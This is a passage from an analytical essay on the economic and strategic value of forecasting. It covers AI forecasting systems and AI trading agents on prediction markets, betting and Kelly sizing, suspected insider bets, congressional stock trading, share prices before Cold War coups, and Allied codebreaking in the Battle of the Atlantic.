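Bridgewater's scores imply that its system typically disagreed with the price by about 21 percentage points, and that the best forecast moved the price only a third of that distance, or 7 points, toward the system's estimate. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the system's estimate is 71% and the true chance is 57%. A bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount based on the system's 71% loses about 3.4% of their money per bet in the long run, while one who bases the stake on the combined forecast of 57% gains about 1%.

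This calculation leaves out trading costs, which could use up much of a 7-point advantage. The 1,610 questions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only 322 markets, each at five dates. The forecast's weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.47. Bridgewater also tested its system on past events, and about 1.65% of search results revealed later information, though these leaks made almost no difference on ForecastBench. On 64 live markets, where leaks were impossible, the system scored 0.100 and the price scored 0.111, but that sample is too small to show which was better.

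Tiwari and colleagues found a smaller gain on 4,974 questions. Their best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Combining the model's forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing forecasts alone by 3.35%, or about 0.0025, which is the penalty for a 5-point error. The models were fairly small and had no web search. They helped more where few people were trading or forecasting. Seeing the existing forecast before making their own cut the benefit by about half. The models' most useful disagreements with existing forecasts may therefore be in small markets, where a bettor can't stake much.

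### Evidence that AI adds little to prices

Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing after the correction for multiple comparisons, and each would have passed if tested on its own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so there is a good case for judging them without the correction. Dominus compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, not the older price in the prompts. That is right for a bettor, who has to trade at the current price, but it understates how much a forecaster improved on the older price. Dominus is a pseudonym, but anyone can rerun the analysis.

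Vaticinus, a group that builds forecasting systems, measured how much a model's forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price. Its paper, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reports an average gain of 0.001 in log score across 370,972 forecasts, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. A Kelly bettor with that advantage would need almost 700 bets to double their money, even without fees. Superforecasters added about 0.09, enough to double the money in eight bets.

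The superforecaster figure comes from one round with 56 market questions, so it could easily be far too high. The AI figure covers models that ForecastBench prompts in a standard way. Outside developers' specialised systems did somewhat better, though the evidence for this is weak. Vaticinus may also have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models aren't enough, just as Bridgewater has an interest in showing that its own system works.

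These findings are compatible. An ordinary model with a simple prompt adds almost nothing to a good market price, while a system that does its own research may add a few percentage points. The best evidence for that gain comes from a company testing its own product.

### AI systems trading real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for a fast version of Grok 4.1.

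Poor forecasts explain much of this. The models could choose from 29 kinds of market, but 71% to 97% of the bets each model held to the end were about the weather, such as the day's highest temperature in New York. The most accurate model won 53% of its weather bets and the least accurate won 16%. Other traders can read professional weather forecasts too, so a model with a basic web search probably had no advantage. Models that did more research did no better.

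Trading costs made the losses worse. The gap between buying and selling prices on these markets is often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 loses 4%, and if it did this six times with its whole account, it would lose 22%. The models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and at most about a third of those sales made a profit.

The AI systems also made bets that were likely to fail together. One version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February after more than two weeks of correct predictions. Five days later, several related bets failed at once, and it lost 9% of its account in about five hours.

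On Polymarket, where the same models could search for their own markets, they lost an average of 1.1% between 9 February and 9 March. That average includes a model that never traded; the other five lost an average of 1.4%. The models had half as much time as on Kalshi and made far fewer trades, so they lost less partly because they bet less. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models also chose better markets or found better prices.

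Those six models are now several generations old. Four newer ones began trading with simulated money in March. Their Polymarket results, which cover only three days, ranged from a 10% loss to a 6% gain.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports results over longer periods, from cryptocurrency trading. It covers 3,505 AI agents that traded their users' money for three weeks in February and March, and a second group that traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group was any good at predicting whether prices would rise or fall. The second group lost money and did worse than the retail traders it was compared with. But users wrote the agents' strategies, so these results are weak evidence of what a well-designed forecasting system could earn.

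Frequent trading can increase a bad forecaster's losses. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a simulation that replays real markets with their fees, a weak model lost more than a program that traded at random, mainly because the model traded far more.

### Choosing and sizing bets

The same forecasts can make or lose money depending on how someone bets on them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, calculated what different betting rules would have earned on 58 bets that their AI system had proposed on Polymarket.

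| Rule | Bets | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every bet that looks profitable | 58 | −10.7% |
| More money on bets with a larger apparent edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on bets that pass checks for confidence, liquidity and overlap | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same 42 bets, with stakes based on a quarter of the Kelly amount | 42 | +15.9% |

Betting more on the largest apparent edges gave by far the worst result. As with Benter's model before he added the odds to it, the forecasts that differed most from the market were often wrong.

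The successful rule also considered how long each bet would tie up money. It ranked bets by expected return per month,

(p/q − 1) × 30/T,

where p is the forecast, q the price and T the number of days until the outcome. A contract at 50 cents with a forecast of 55% that settles in ten days scores 0.30. One with a forecast of 70% that settles in 300 days scores only 0.04.

Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount leaves even more room for error than staking half. Suppose the price is 50 cents and the bettor believes the chance is 70%. With the full Kelly stake, their money grows only if the true chance is above about 60%. With a quarter of that stake, 52.5% is enough. But when the forecast is right and the edge is small, the quarter stake grows their money at slightly less than half the maximum rate.

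Wang and colleagues' result is weak evidence that their particular rule works. The profit was $131, they were testing their own system, and some of the bets had not yet settled. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than forecasting 50% every time. But the range of returns, from −55.5% to +15.9%, shows that a forecaster's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its likely profits.

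### From $35 to $2 million

In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported much better results from private traders. The founder of Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed him but didn't publish any trading records.

This is a gain of about 57,000-fold, or nearly 16 doublings. The number of bets needed depends on how wrong the prices were. The table assumes that the bettor stakes the full Kelly amount, waits for each bet to settle before making the next, and pays no fees.

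| True chance when the price is 50 cents | Successive bets needed | Bets per day over seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 2,200 | 10 |
| 60% | about 540 | 2.6 |
| 70% | about 130 | 0.6 |

The real account can't have grown this smoothly. With $2 million, the full Kelly stake on a 5-point edge is $200,000, but Alexander writes that people can typically bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A $5,000 limit per bet would have begun to matter once the account reached $50,000, which would take about 1,450 bets with a 55% chance of winning at a price implying 50%. After that, each bet would make $500 on average, so the remaining $1.95 million would take another 3,900 bets.

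That makes about 175 bets a week, which is possible for an AI that bets on hundreds of markets. But in the early months each bet would use a tenth of the account, so the AI could have only ten bets open at once, and each would have to settle within about ten hours. It seems more likely that many of the early mispricings were much larger than 5 points. Someone with $35 can bet in markets too small to be worth a professional trader's time.

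A bettor with no edge who trades at fair prices has at most about a one in 57,000 chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million by luck. This limit holds for any betting strategy, because fair bets leave the bettor's expected wealth at $35. Fees make the chance smaller.

If tens of thousands of people tried, one might succeed by luck, and people would hear about that one. The founder could also have afforded to lose $35 several times, and Alexander doesn't say whether the founder had other accounts that failed. But Preseen has other evidence of skill, including first place for its bot in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, so selection is more likely to have exaggerated the gain than to account for all of it.

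Smaller successes are much weaker evidence of an edge. The Currency's *Why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets* describes a former line cook in Detroit who turned about $2,000 into $41,000, first by betting on snowfall and then with a sports strategy he developed with AI's help. Someone with no edge could have up to a one-in-twenty chance of a gain that large.

Alexander asked the Preseen founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again in the next seven months. The founder said no, because Kalshi had only a limited amount of easy money and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what remained.

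Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $24 billion of trades in one month, according to The Free Press. Benter's best reported season in Hong Kong earned him about 0.5% of all the money bet there. The same share of $24 billion a month would be about $1.4 billion a year. One group would probably earn less, because trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands, and the busiest markets tend to have the most accurate prices.

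A system that could also beat the stock market would have far more room to grow. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, told Alexander that it was beating the market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether shares in general rose or fell. Alexander acknowledged that this could be luck and didn't say how long it had lasted.

### Why some mispricing remains

If AI makes good forecasts cheap, competition should remove most of the easy profits, but it can't remove all of them. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of research. Traders would stop doing research, and prices would no longer reflect the information.

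In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders either pay for information or learn what they can from the price. Random buying and selling by others keeps the price from fully reflecting what the informed traders know. As more traders pay for information, the price reflects more of it and their advantage shrinks. The number of informed traders stops growing when the extra profit from being informed only just covers the cost of the information.

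Cheaper forecasts could make smaller pricing errors worth trading on. As a rough calculation, suppose an AI forecast costs $8, the price Alexander paid, and a trader has to check ten markets to find one that is mispriced, so each opportunity costs $80 to find. If the trader can bet $1,000 at 50 cents, the price has to be wrong by 4 cents to cover that cost. If they can bet $10,000, 0.4 cents is enough. If forecasts became ten times cheaper, 0.4 cents would also be enough for the $1,000 bet, although trading fees would still make small errors unprofitable to trade on. A team of human superforecasters that charged tens of thousands of dollars would cost more than either bet could win.

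Traders who use similar AI systems will tend to find the same mispriced contracts, and their bets will quickly correct the prices. Once the price reflects a popular model's forecast, another trader gains nothing by running that model. Alur and colleagues point out that widespread AI forecasting could make markets harder to predict, so that forecasting systems would have to keep changing.

Similar systems also make similar mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model trade with one another on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula for correlated bets, ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would still be worth about 1.4. A market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared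 with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

Part of the cause was preference training, which developers use to make models give answers people like. In one pair of otherwise matched models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Models from different companies had a lower correlation, 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. The quiz was about common misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would be on real markets.

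If many traders rely on similar models, their shared errors could push a price away from the true probability. A group with a different and better forecaster could then profit by betting against those traders. The more money they had put behind the mistake, the more the group could bet before the price corrected.

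## Foresight about political outcomes

Some people have made money from political events by drawing better conclusions than others from information anyone could have gathered, and others have done so by knowing a secret. Forecasting skill, whether human or AI, helps only with the first. But someone who knows a secret plan can forecast one event almost perfectly, so the profits from secrets give a rough idea of the most that political foresight could earn.

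### Théo's bet on the 2024 election

The largest known bet on an election came from a French trader who calls himself Théo. In autumn 2024 he staked about $80 million on Polymarket, mainly on Donald Trump beating Kamala Harris, and made about $85 million in profit. Joe Nocera interviewed him for The Free Press, in an article that Packer (2024) reprinted as *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump’s Win*. Estimates of his profit vary with the accounts attributed to him. Entrepreneur reports that Bloomberg first counted $48 million in four accounts and later about $85 million in eleven, while The Block cites an estimate of nearly $79 million in nine.

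Théo thought the polls were missing Trump supporters who avoided pollsters or hid their views. He knew of American research in which people said how their friends and acquaintances would vote. In 2016 and 2020, those answers predicted the national popular vote better than what people said about their own vote. Théo had already bet $30 million when he paid the polling firm YouGov to ask a similar question about neighbours. YouGov polled about 1,200 people in each of three closely fought states.

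| State | People's own votes | Their neighbours' votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Harris 49–46 | Trump 52–37 | Trump by 1.4 points |
| Pennsylvania | Harris 49–47 | Trump 52–37 | Trump by 1.7 points |
| Wisconsin | Trump 48–47 | Trump 52–36 | Trump by 0.9 points |

The neighbour question gave the right winner in all three states, but it overstated Trump's lead by 13 to 15 points. The ordinary question was never off by more than 5 points. The neighbour poll was therefore useful at most as a sign that the ordinary polls leaned towards Harris.

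Théo then turned the poll into a probability. He gave Trump a 60% chance in each of the three states, leaving Harris with 40%, and assumed that she needed all three to become president. If the results were independent, her chance of winning all three would be 0.4³, or 6.4%. Théo put her chance of becoming president at 10% and Trump's at 90%.

But these states tend to swing together, and polls that are wrong in one are often wrong in the others. If the same candidate always won all three, Harris's chance would be 40%. If the candidates' margins had a correlation of 0.8, her chance would be about 25% and Trump's about 75%. Théo was also reassured that his poll matched Polymarket's odds, which gave Trump a 55–60% chance in the three states. His own bets may have helped push those odds up.

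Théo sold nearly all his liquid assets to raise his stake. At a price of 60 cents, a bettor who follows the Kelly criterion and believes the chance of winning is 90% stakes 75% of their money. If the true chance was 75%, the Kelly stake was only 37.5%, and anyone who kept staking 75% on bets like this would lose about 4% of their money per bet in the long run.

He had also bet nearly as much as the market could absorb. According to Sherwood News, four of his accounts held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the presidency and over 40% of those on Trump winning the popular vote. He couldn't have sold them without crashing the price, and he told Nocera that no other market would have let him bet so much.

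### How much one win proves

Suppose a reader thought before the election that Théo was equally likely to be skilled or merely lucky. "Skilled" means here that his 90% was right, and "lucky" means that the market's 60% was right. After Trump's victory, the probability of skill is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

The win should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the bettor was skilled only from 50% to 60%. Even if a skilled bettor would have known the result for certain, the estimate would rise only to 62.5%, because an unskilled bettor would also have won more often than not.

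Théo also won his bet on the popular vote, but this adds little evidence of skill. A candidate who wins the popular vote nearly always wins the presidency, so the two bets are nearly one bet at longer odds. Théo gave Trump a 65% chance of winning the popular vote. If a fair price for that bet was 35 cents, winning both bets would raise the probability that he was skilled to about 65%.

Each win at 60 cents multiplies the odds in favour of skill by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Théo would need eight wins in a row for the reader to be 95% confident that he is skilled, which would take about three decades of presidential elections. Benter could run the same kind of test on his horse-racing model in a few weeks.

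At least Théo was already known before he won. Three days before the election, *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) described his $30 million of bets.

The best evidence for Théo's skill is his method, because other people had tested it. The researchers who developed the question about friends and acquaintances also had success with it in four European elections. Théo probably did have an edge, but a smaller one than he believed. He is unlikely to have it again, because he has made his method public and others can run a neighbour poll at very little cost compared with what he won.

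### Share prices before secret coups

Secrets should give a much larger edge than polls. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), Dube, Kaplan and Naidu looked for signs that people had traded on secret plans by the US government and its allies to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. Companies whose property those governments had seized stood to get it back. If the plans leaked to traders, the companies' shares should have risen before the public knew about the plans.

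Dube and colleagues studied Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. In all five countries, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had tried to change the regime, the government had seized property from a listed company, and the planning documents had since become public. The researchers used the documents to date 22 secret decisions made between 1952 and 1973. Most of the decisions moved a coup closer, such as President Eisenhower's approval of the plan for Iran on 11 July 1953, but five scaled back or cancelled an operation.

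For each decision, the study measured how much the companies' shares moved beyond what the wider stock market would explain. It also allowed for exposure, the value of the seized property as a share of the company's market value. A company with 100% exposure would have gained 9.4% in the four days from an authorisation and 13.4% in sixteen days. The average company's exposure was about 18%, so its shares rose by about 1.6% in four days.

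The effect is unlikely to be a coincidence, because it disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates 5 to 40 days earlier or later. Similar companies with nothing at stake also showed no effect. On days when *The New York Times* had no story naming the country and its leader, the estimate was higher, at 12.5%.

Cuba was the exception, with no clear effect. The planned invasion was widely known, and traders may also have doubted that it would work. In the four countries where the coup succeeded, about three quarters of the total rise in share prices came from the secret decisions and the rest from the coup itself.

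Dube and colleagues could not identify the traders, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what the secrets were worth. A trader who bought the affected companies' shares after each authorisation, weighted towards the most exposed, and bet against them after each cancellation would have gained an average of 2.6% in four days. Over all 22 decisions this compounds to about 75%, which is only 2.7% a year more than the market when spread over 21 years.

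A trader could have earned more by borrowing or by holding the shares for longer. But even someone who learned all of these secrets would have had only about one chance a year to use them, and most of the companies were large businesses that depended only a little on any one country. Contracts that pay out on the event itself, like Polymarket's, allow a much more concentrated bet.

### What legislators earn from what they know

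Members of the US Congress can learn early about new laws, investigations and government contracts, and they own shares in the companies affected. *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate* (Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) found that shares senators bought between 1993 and 1998 beat the market by 0.85% a month, or more than 10% a year. A later study led by Ziobrowski found that shares bought by members of the House of Representatives beat it by about 6% a year.

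Eggers and Hainmueller, in *Capitol Losses* (2013), argue that neither result shows widespread insider trading. Four senators made nearly half of the Senate trades, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant when each senator counted equally. In the House, the shares that members sold went on to do as well as the ones they bought, which one would not expect of people with inside information.

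They then collected 48,309 trades from 2004 to 2008 and found no sign of good timing. They also worked out what members owned, including shares held without trading. An investment of $100 in the average member's portfolio would have shrunk to $69 by the end of 2008, compared with $80 in an index fund. Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, reach a similar conclusion for 2012 to 2023, finding that members' trades mostly followed professional recommendations and the mood on social media.

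But an average over hundreds of members of Congress could hide a few who do very well. *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compared members who rose to party leadership with similar members who did not. Both groups were poor investors at first. After their promotion, the leaders outperformed the others by 47 percentage points a year.

This would be an extraordinary advantage, comparable to Medallion's returns, but the estimate is based on only twenty leaders, so the true figure could be much lower. It is also hard to reconcile with Eggers and Hainmueller's finding that members in leadership positions did worse than the market, although their study also included committee leaders and covered only five years.

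If the advantage is real, only part of it is foresight, because leaders also help decide what Congress does. Wei and Zhou report in *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, their summary of the research, that companies whose shares leaders bought went on to win more government contracts, including more awarded without competition. The leaders' parties also became more likely to vote for bills that helped those companies. Companies whose shares leaders sold were more likely to face an investigation or hearing in the following months.

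Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that most members don't profit from what they know because the money is not worth the risk of prosecution or of losing an election.

### Suspected insider bets in 2026

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say that Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan the raid, used classified information to bet on the capture through Polymarket. Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, reports that Van Dyke staked about $34,000 and made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, according to ABC News' *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026).

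These figures imply an average price of about 8 cents per dollar of payout, which corresponds to a chance of about 8%. A skilled outsider might have put the chance at 12%. With the same stake, the outsider would make $17,000 on average, but would have an 88% chance of losing the whole $34,000. Someone who knew about the raid would lose only if it failed or missed the contract's deadline.

Other bets are suspicious because of their timing. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that bet on a US strike on Iran in the hours before the attack of February 2026. They paid as little as 10 cents per contract and together made about $1.2 million. As in most of the known cases, the contracts depended on whether something would happen by a certain date, which gives a large advantage to anyone who knows the timetable.

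Mitts and Ofir, whose work Nechepurenko cites, estimate that suspicious trades on Polymarket made about $143 million over two years. They looked for large, well-timed and profitable bets that mostly went in one direction. The trades they picked out won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. But the method can't distinguish traders who had secret information from those who had done better research, so it could also flag bets like Théo's, which were large, one-sided and profitable.

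Van Dyke's case will help settle how US law treats such bets. Prosecutors charged him in April with insider trading, fraud and theft of classified information, and the federal commodities regulator brought a civil case. His lawyers say he was gambling and argue that commodities law covers such a contract only if the event has a direct economic consequence, and that Maduro's removal had none. The prosecutors reply that the contracts "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). At a hearing on 7 October, the judge seemed to lean towards the prosecution and mentioned Venezuela's oil. The trial is due to begin on 7 December.

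Polymarket already required users to promise not to bet on inside information. After Van Dyke's arrest, it said it would monitor trading more closely, as ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026) reports. These measures should reduce the profits from secrets, but people can still bet on a better analysis of public information. Having fewer insiders would even help a group with an unusually good forecaster, because anyone who bets against an insider usually loses.

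### Forecasting the effects of an action

A bettor needs to know only how likely an event is, but a group that wants to change the outcome needs conditional forecasts. For example, a government might want to know how likely a rival is to invade a neighbour with and without a threat of sanctions.

Conditional forecasts, such as how a rival will respond if a government threatens it, are harder to check because only one of the two futures happens. If the government makes the threat, nobody will learn what the rival would have done without it. A question can't be scored if its condition isn't met. If conditions are met a fifth of the time, a forecaster who needs 350 results to confirm a 0.02 advantage in Brier score has to answer about 1,750 questions. Prediction markets also have to refund every bet whose condition isn't met, which is one reason they offer few such contracts.

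Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can be misleading. Alexander gives the example of someone asking whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already in trouble. A bad economy would then tend to follow a Democratic victory, even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already weak. If it is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning the election, and a recession has a 90% chance of following whoever wins. If it is strong, the figures are 30% and 10%. The correct conditional forecasts are

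recession if the opposition wins: (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1) / 0.55 = 68%

recession if the opposition loses: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1) / 0.45 = 28%.

The two numbers differ by 40 percentage points, although the election has no effect on the economy. A forecaster who gave them would get the best possible average score, but a voter who took them as advice would be badly wrong.

One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each set of background conditions. In the example, a forecaster who first assumed that the economy was weak would see that a recession was 90% likely whoever won. Real questions have many such conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people. At $8 per forecast, an AI system could cover them all for about $8,200. At least one company is trying something similar, according to Alexander, but nobody has published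 a study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters.

Tests of AI on such questions were at an early stage in late 2026. Several forecasting companies already sold conditional forecasts, but the main evidence on their quality was still the Forecasting Research Institute's discouraging 2025 test. The institute was preparing a new benchmark and expected results within a few months.

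The institute was also using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change a single decision and play on from the same point many times. They can then compare the outcomes with and without the change, and score forecasts of what the decision caused. Real politics is much harder to predict than a game. The institute's experts hope only that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be about the same in both.

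Until there are better results, a group can't assume that a system as good as superforecasters at predicting events is equally good at choosing policies. The group could test the system on small decisions it makes repeatedly, but not on a war or a coup. For example, a campaign could send volunteers to randomly chosen districts and check whether the system had correctly predicted the volunteers' effect.

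### When a forecast changes the event

A forecast can also change what it predicts once other people hear of it. Nechepurenko notes that journalists, donors and institutions increasingly treat market prices as a guide to what will happen. When Théo's purchases pushed Trump's odds above 60%, rumours spread that someone was trying to create momentum for the campaign. Théo said he had no political aim and only wanted to make money.

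Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance if everyone thinks the race is hopeless, and every 10 points in the published forecast attract enough donors and volunteers to add another 4 points. If the published forecast is f, the candidate's true chance is

0.3 + 0.4f.

Only a forecast of 50% proves accurate. If a supporter buys enough contracts to push the published forecast to 60%, the true chance of winning rises to 54%, so the supporter gains 4 percentage points by making the forecast less accurate. Nobody has measured how strongly donors and voters respond to market prices, so the real effect could be much smaller.

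A published warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose a coup has a 60% chance if nobody predicts it, and every 10 points in a published forecast lead the president to take precautions that lower the chance by 5 points. An analyst who publishes 60% cuts the chance to 30% and will look too pessimistic. An analyst who wants an accurate record should publish 40%, which leaves the chance at 40% but prevents fewer coups than publishing 60%.

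A group that wants to profit from a forecast, or use it to surprise a rival, has a good reason to keep it private. But acting on the forecast can reveal it. Anyone who saw the price of bets on an attack on Iran jump in February could have taken it as a warning, and the people with the most to gain from that warning were in Iran.

### The means to act

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. He quotes the author Carissa Véliz as saying that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. A group that can do this hardly needs a forecaster, and a group with no power can do little with a forecast except bet on it.

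Most political groups are somewhere in between, and the value of a forecast to them depends on how they can act on it. Suppose a party can afford one serious campaign and has three seats it might win. The campaign would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points in the closest race and by 1 point in each of the other two. The party can't tell which race is closest, so if it chooses at random, it gains 2.3 points on average.

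A perfect forecaster would raise the gain to 5 points. A forecaster who identified the closest race 60% of the time would raise it to 3.4 points, an improvement of 1.1 points. If the party values a seat at $10 million, that improvement is worth about $107,000. A party with twice the influence on each race would gain twice as much from the same forecasts, and one that couldn't afford a campaign would gain nothing. A bettor could profit from all three races without influencing them.

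Forecasts therefore tend to be worth most to groups that are already powerful. Allen Dulles, who headed the CIA during the planning of the coup in Guatemala, was a former director of the United Fruit Company, which had lost property there. The telephone company ITT had lost about $107 million of assets in Chile and offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow President Allende, according to Dube and colleagues. A trader who learned of these plans could earn a few percent on the companies' shares. The companies stood to get their property back, but only because a government with spies, money and soldiers was willing to act.

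## Reading a rival's plans: codebreaking in the Second World War

Armed forces can act on a forecast in ways that most bettors and political groups can't. During the Second World War, codebreakers on both sides sometimes read the enemy's orders before they were carried out, which gave them better information than any forecaster could offer. Their results therefore give a rough upper limit on the military value of predicting a rival's moves. The limit is rough because codebreakers learned nothing about plans the enemy never sent by radio, some of which a good forecaster might have guessed.

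Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the enemy's most important encrypted messages, above all those Germany enciphered on its Enigma machines. An Enigma machine replaced each letter of a message with another, using rotors and cables that operators could set up in trillions of ways. Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the German army and air force machines before the war. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, built on this work with machines that searched for each day's settings. They read German air force messages regularly from spring 1940, and the German navy's main cipher from mid-1941, after the Royal Navy captured a machine and its instructions from a submarine. The codebreakers had to start again each day when the settings changed, and a message could take anything from an hour to more than a week to read.

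### The ten-month gap in the Atlantic

Britain couldn't fight without the food, fuel and weapons that merchant ships brought across the Atlantic in convoys. German submarines, or U-boats, spread out in long patrol lines to look for the convoys. A U-boat that found one followed it and radioed its position, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats from shore, ordered others to join the attack. Bletchley had a great many of these radio messages to read, and the Allies used what it learned to send convoys around the patrol lines.

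At the start of February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a new Enigma cipher, which the Allies couldn't read until December. The Allies could read the U-boats' messages before and after this gap, which makes it a rough natural experiment. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) describes it from both sides. Beesly and Knowles had tracked U-boats for the British and American navies, and Rohwer was a German naval historian. Rohwer's figures show how often U-boats found the convoys.

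| Period | Could the Allies read the U-boats' messages? | Share of convoys that U-boats found |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | Yes, almost at once | 4% |
| September–December 1941 | Yes, after a short delay | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | No | 34% |
| Early 1943 | Yes, often almost at once | 20% |

The share of convoys that U-boats found nearly doubled between late 1941 and late 1942, although Dönitz had only a few more U-boats on the North Atlantic routes. In early 1943 he had about 40 there, up from 24, but they found a smaller share of the convoys. The risk of a convoy being found by any one U-boat had fallen by almost two thirds.

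In January 1943 Dönitz wrote in his war diary that it was "quite inexplicable" how stubbornly the British had kept to almost the same convoy routes for six months. Once the Allies could read his messages again, they also spread the convoys out, and U-boats found only one in the first two weeks of January. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1953), a once-secret US Navy study, found that the Allies diverted all but one of the convoys between Britain and America at least once between December 1942 and May 1943. U-boats were clearly the reason for about a fifth of these diversions, and plausibly for perhaps half. But the analysts couldn't tell which ones were due to decrypted messages and which to other sources, such as air reconnaissance.

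Shipping losses are harder to interpret. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year, after Bletchley broke the naval cipher. During the gap in codebreaking, losses rose to about 500,000 tons in March 1942 and about 700,000 in November, then halved in December. But *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-boats in World War II* (Russell, 1980) reports that the Allies deciphered most of December's messages too late to use them, so most of that drop must have had other causes. The Germans blamed bad weather.

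### What else changed

The gap began just after the United States entered the war. In the first half of 1942, U-boats found many ships sailing alone along the American coast with little protection. Rohwer thinks losing the cipher had little effect before July, because the U-boats there operated alone and sent few messages. British intelligence had predicted this campaign and warned Washington, but the US Navy had no organisation that could use the warning. Coastal convoys eventually reduced shipping losses while the Allies still couldn't read the cipher.

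Shipping losses fell in 1941 partly because of codebreaking and partly because Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean. Hinsley cites a calculation that decrypts saved about 350 ships in the second half of that year, after allowing for the number of U-boats at sea.

By March 1943 Dönitz had about 70 U-boats in the convoy area, twice as many as in December, and the Allies often couldn't route convoys around them. In the first twenty days of March, four eastbound convoys lost 40 of their 202 ships. Two months later Dönitz withdrew the U-boats. The US Navy study gives the losses on each side in the North Atlantic.

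| 1943 | Ships sunk | U-boats sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.6 |

Until that spring, convoys took three or four days to cross a stretch of 600 to 800 miles that most Allied patrol aircraft couldn't reach, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Allies then covered it with long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers. Their escort ships also had better radar, and equipment that located U-boats from their radio signals. Codebreaking alone can't explain such a sudden change, since the Allies had been reading the cipher since December. But it did get faster, with the share of decrypted messages that they read within a day rising from 12% in March to 44% in April.

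German tactics mattered as well. In *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, Lloyd, MacKay and Price simulated what would have happened if U-boats had fired salvos into large convoys from a distance instead of slipping inside them. They conclude that the salvos would have sunk more ships that winter and might have prevented the defeat in May, though the Allies would still have won eventually.

Historians weigh these causes differently. Rohwer ranks Ultra first among the reasons for the Allied victory in spring 1943, and thinks the turning point would have come months later without it. Beesly agrees that the Allies would have won anyway, but later and with heavier losses. Hinsley gives Ultra sole credit for steering convoys away from U-boats, but only part of the credit for the offensive that defeated the U-boats.

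### German codebreakers and the convoys

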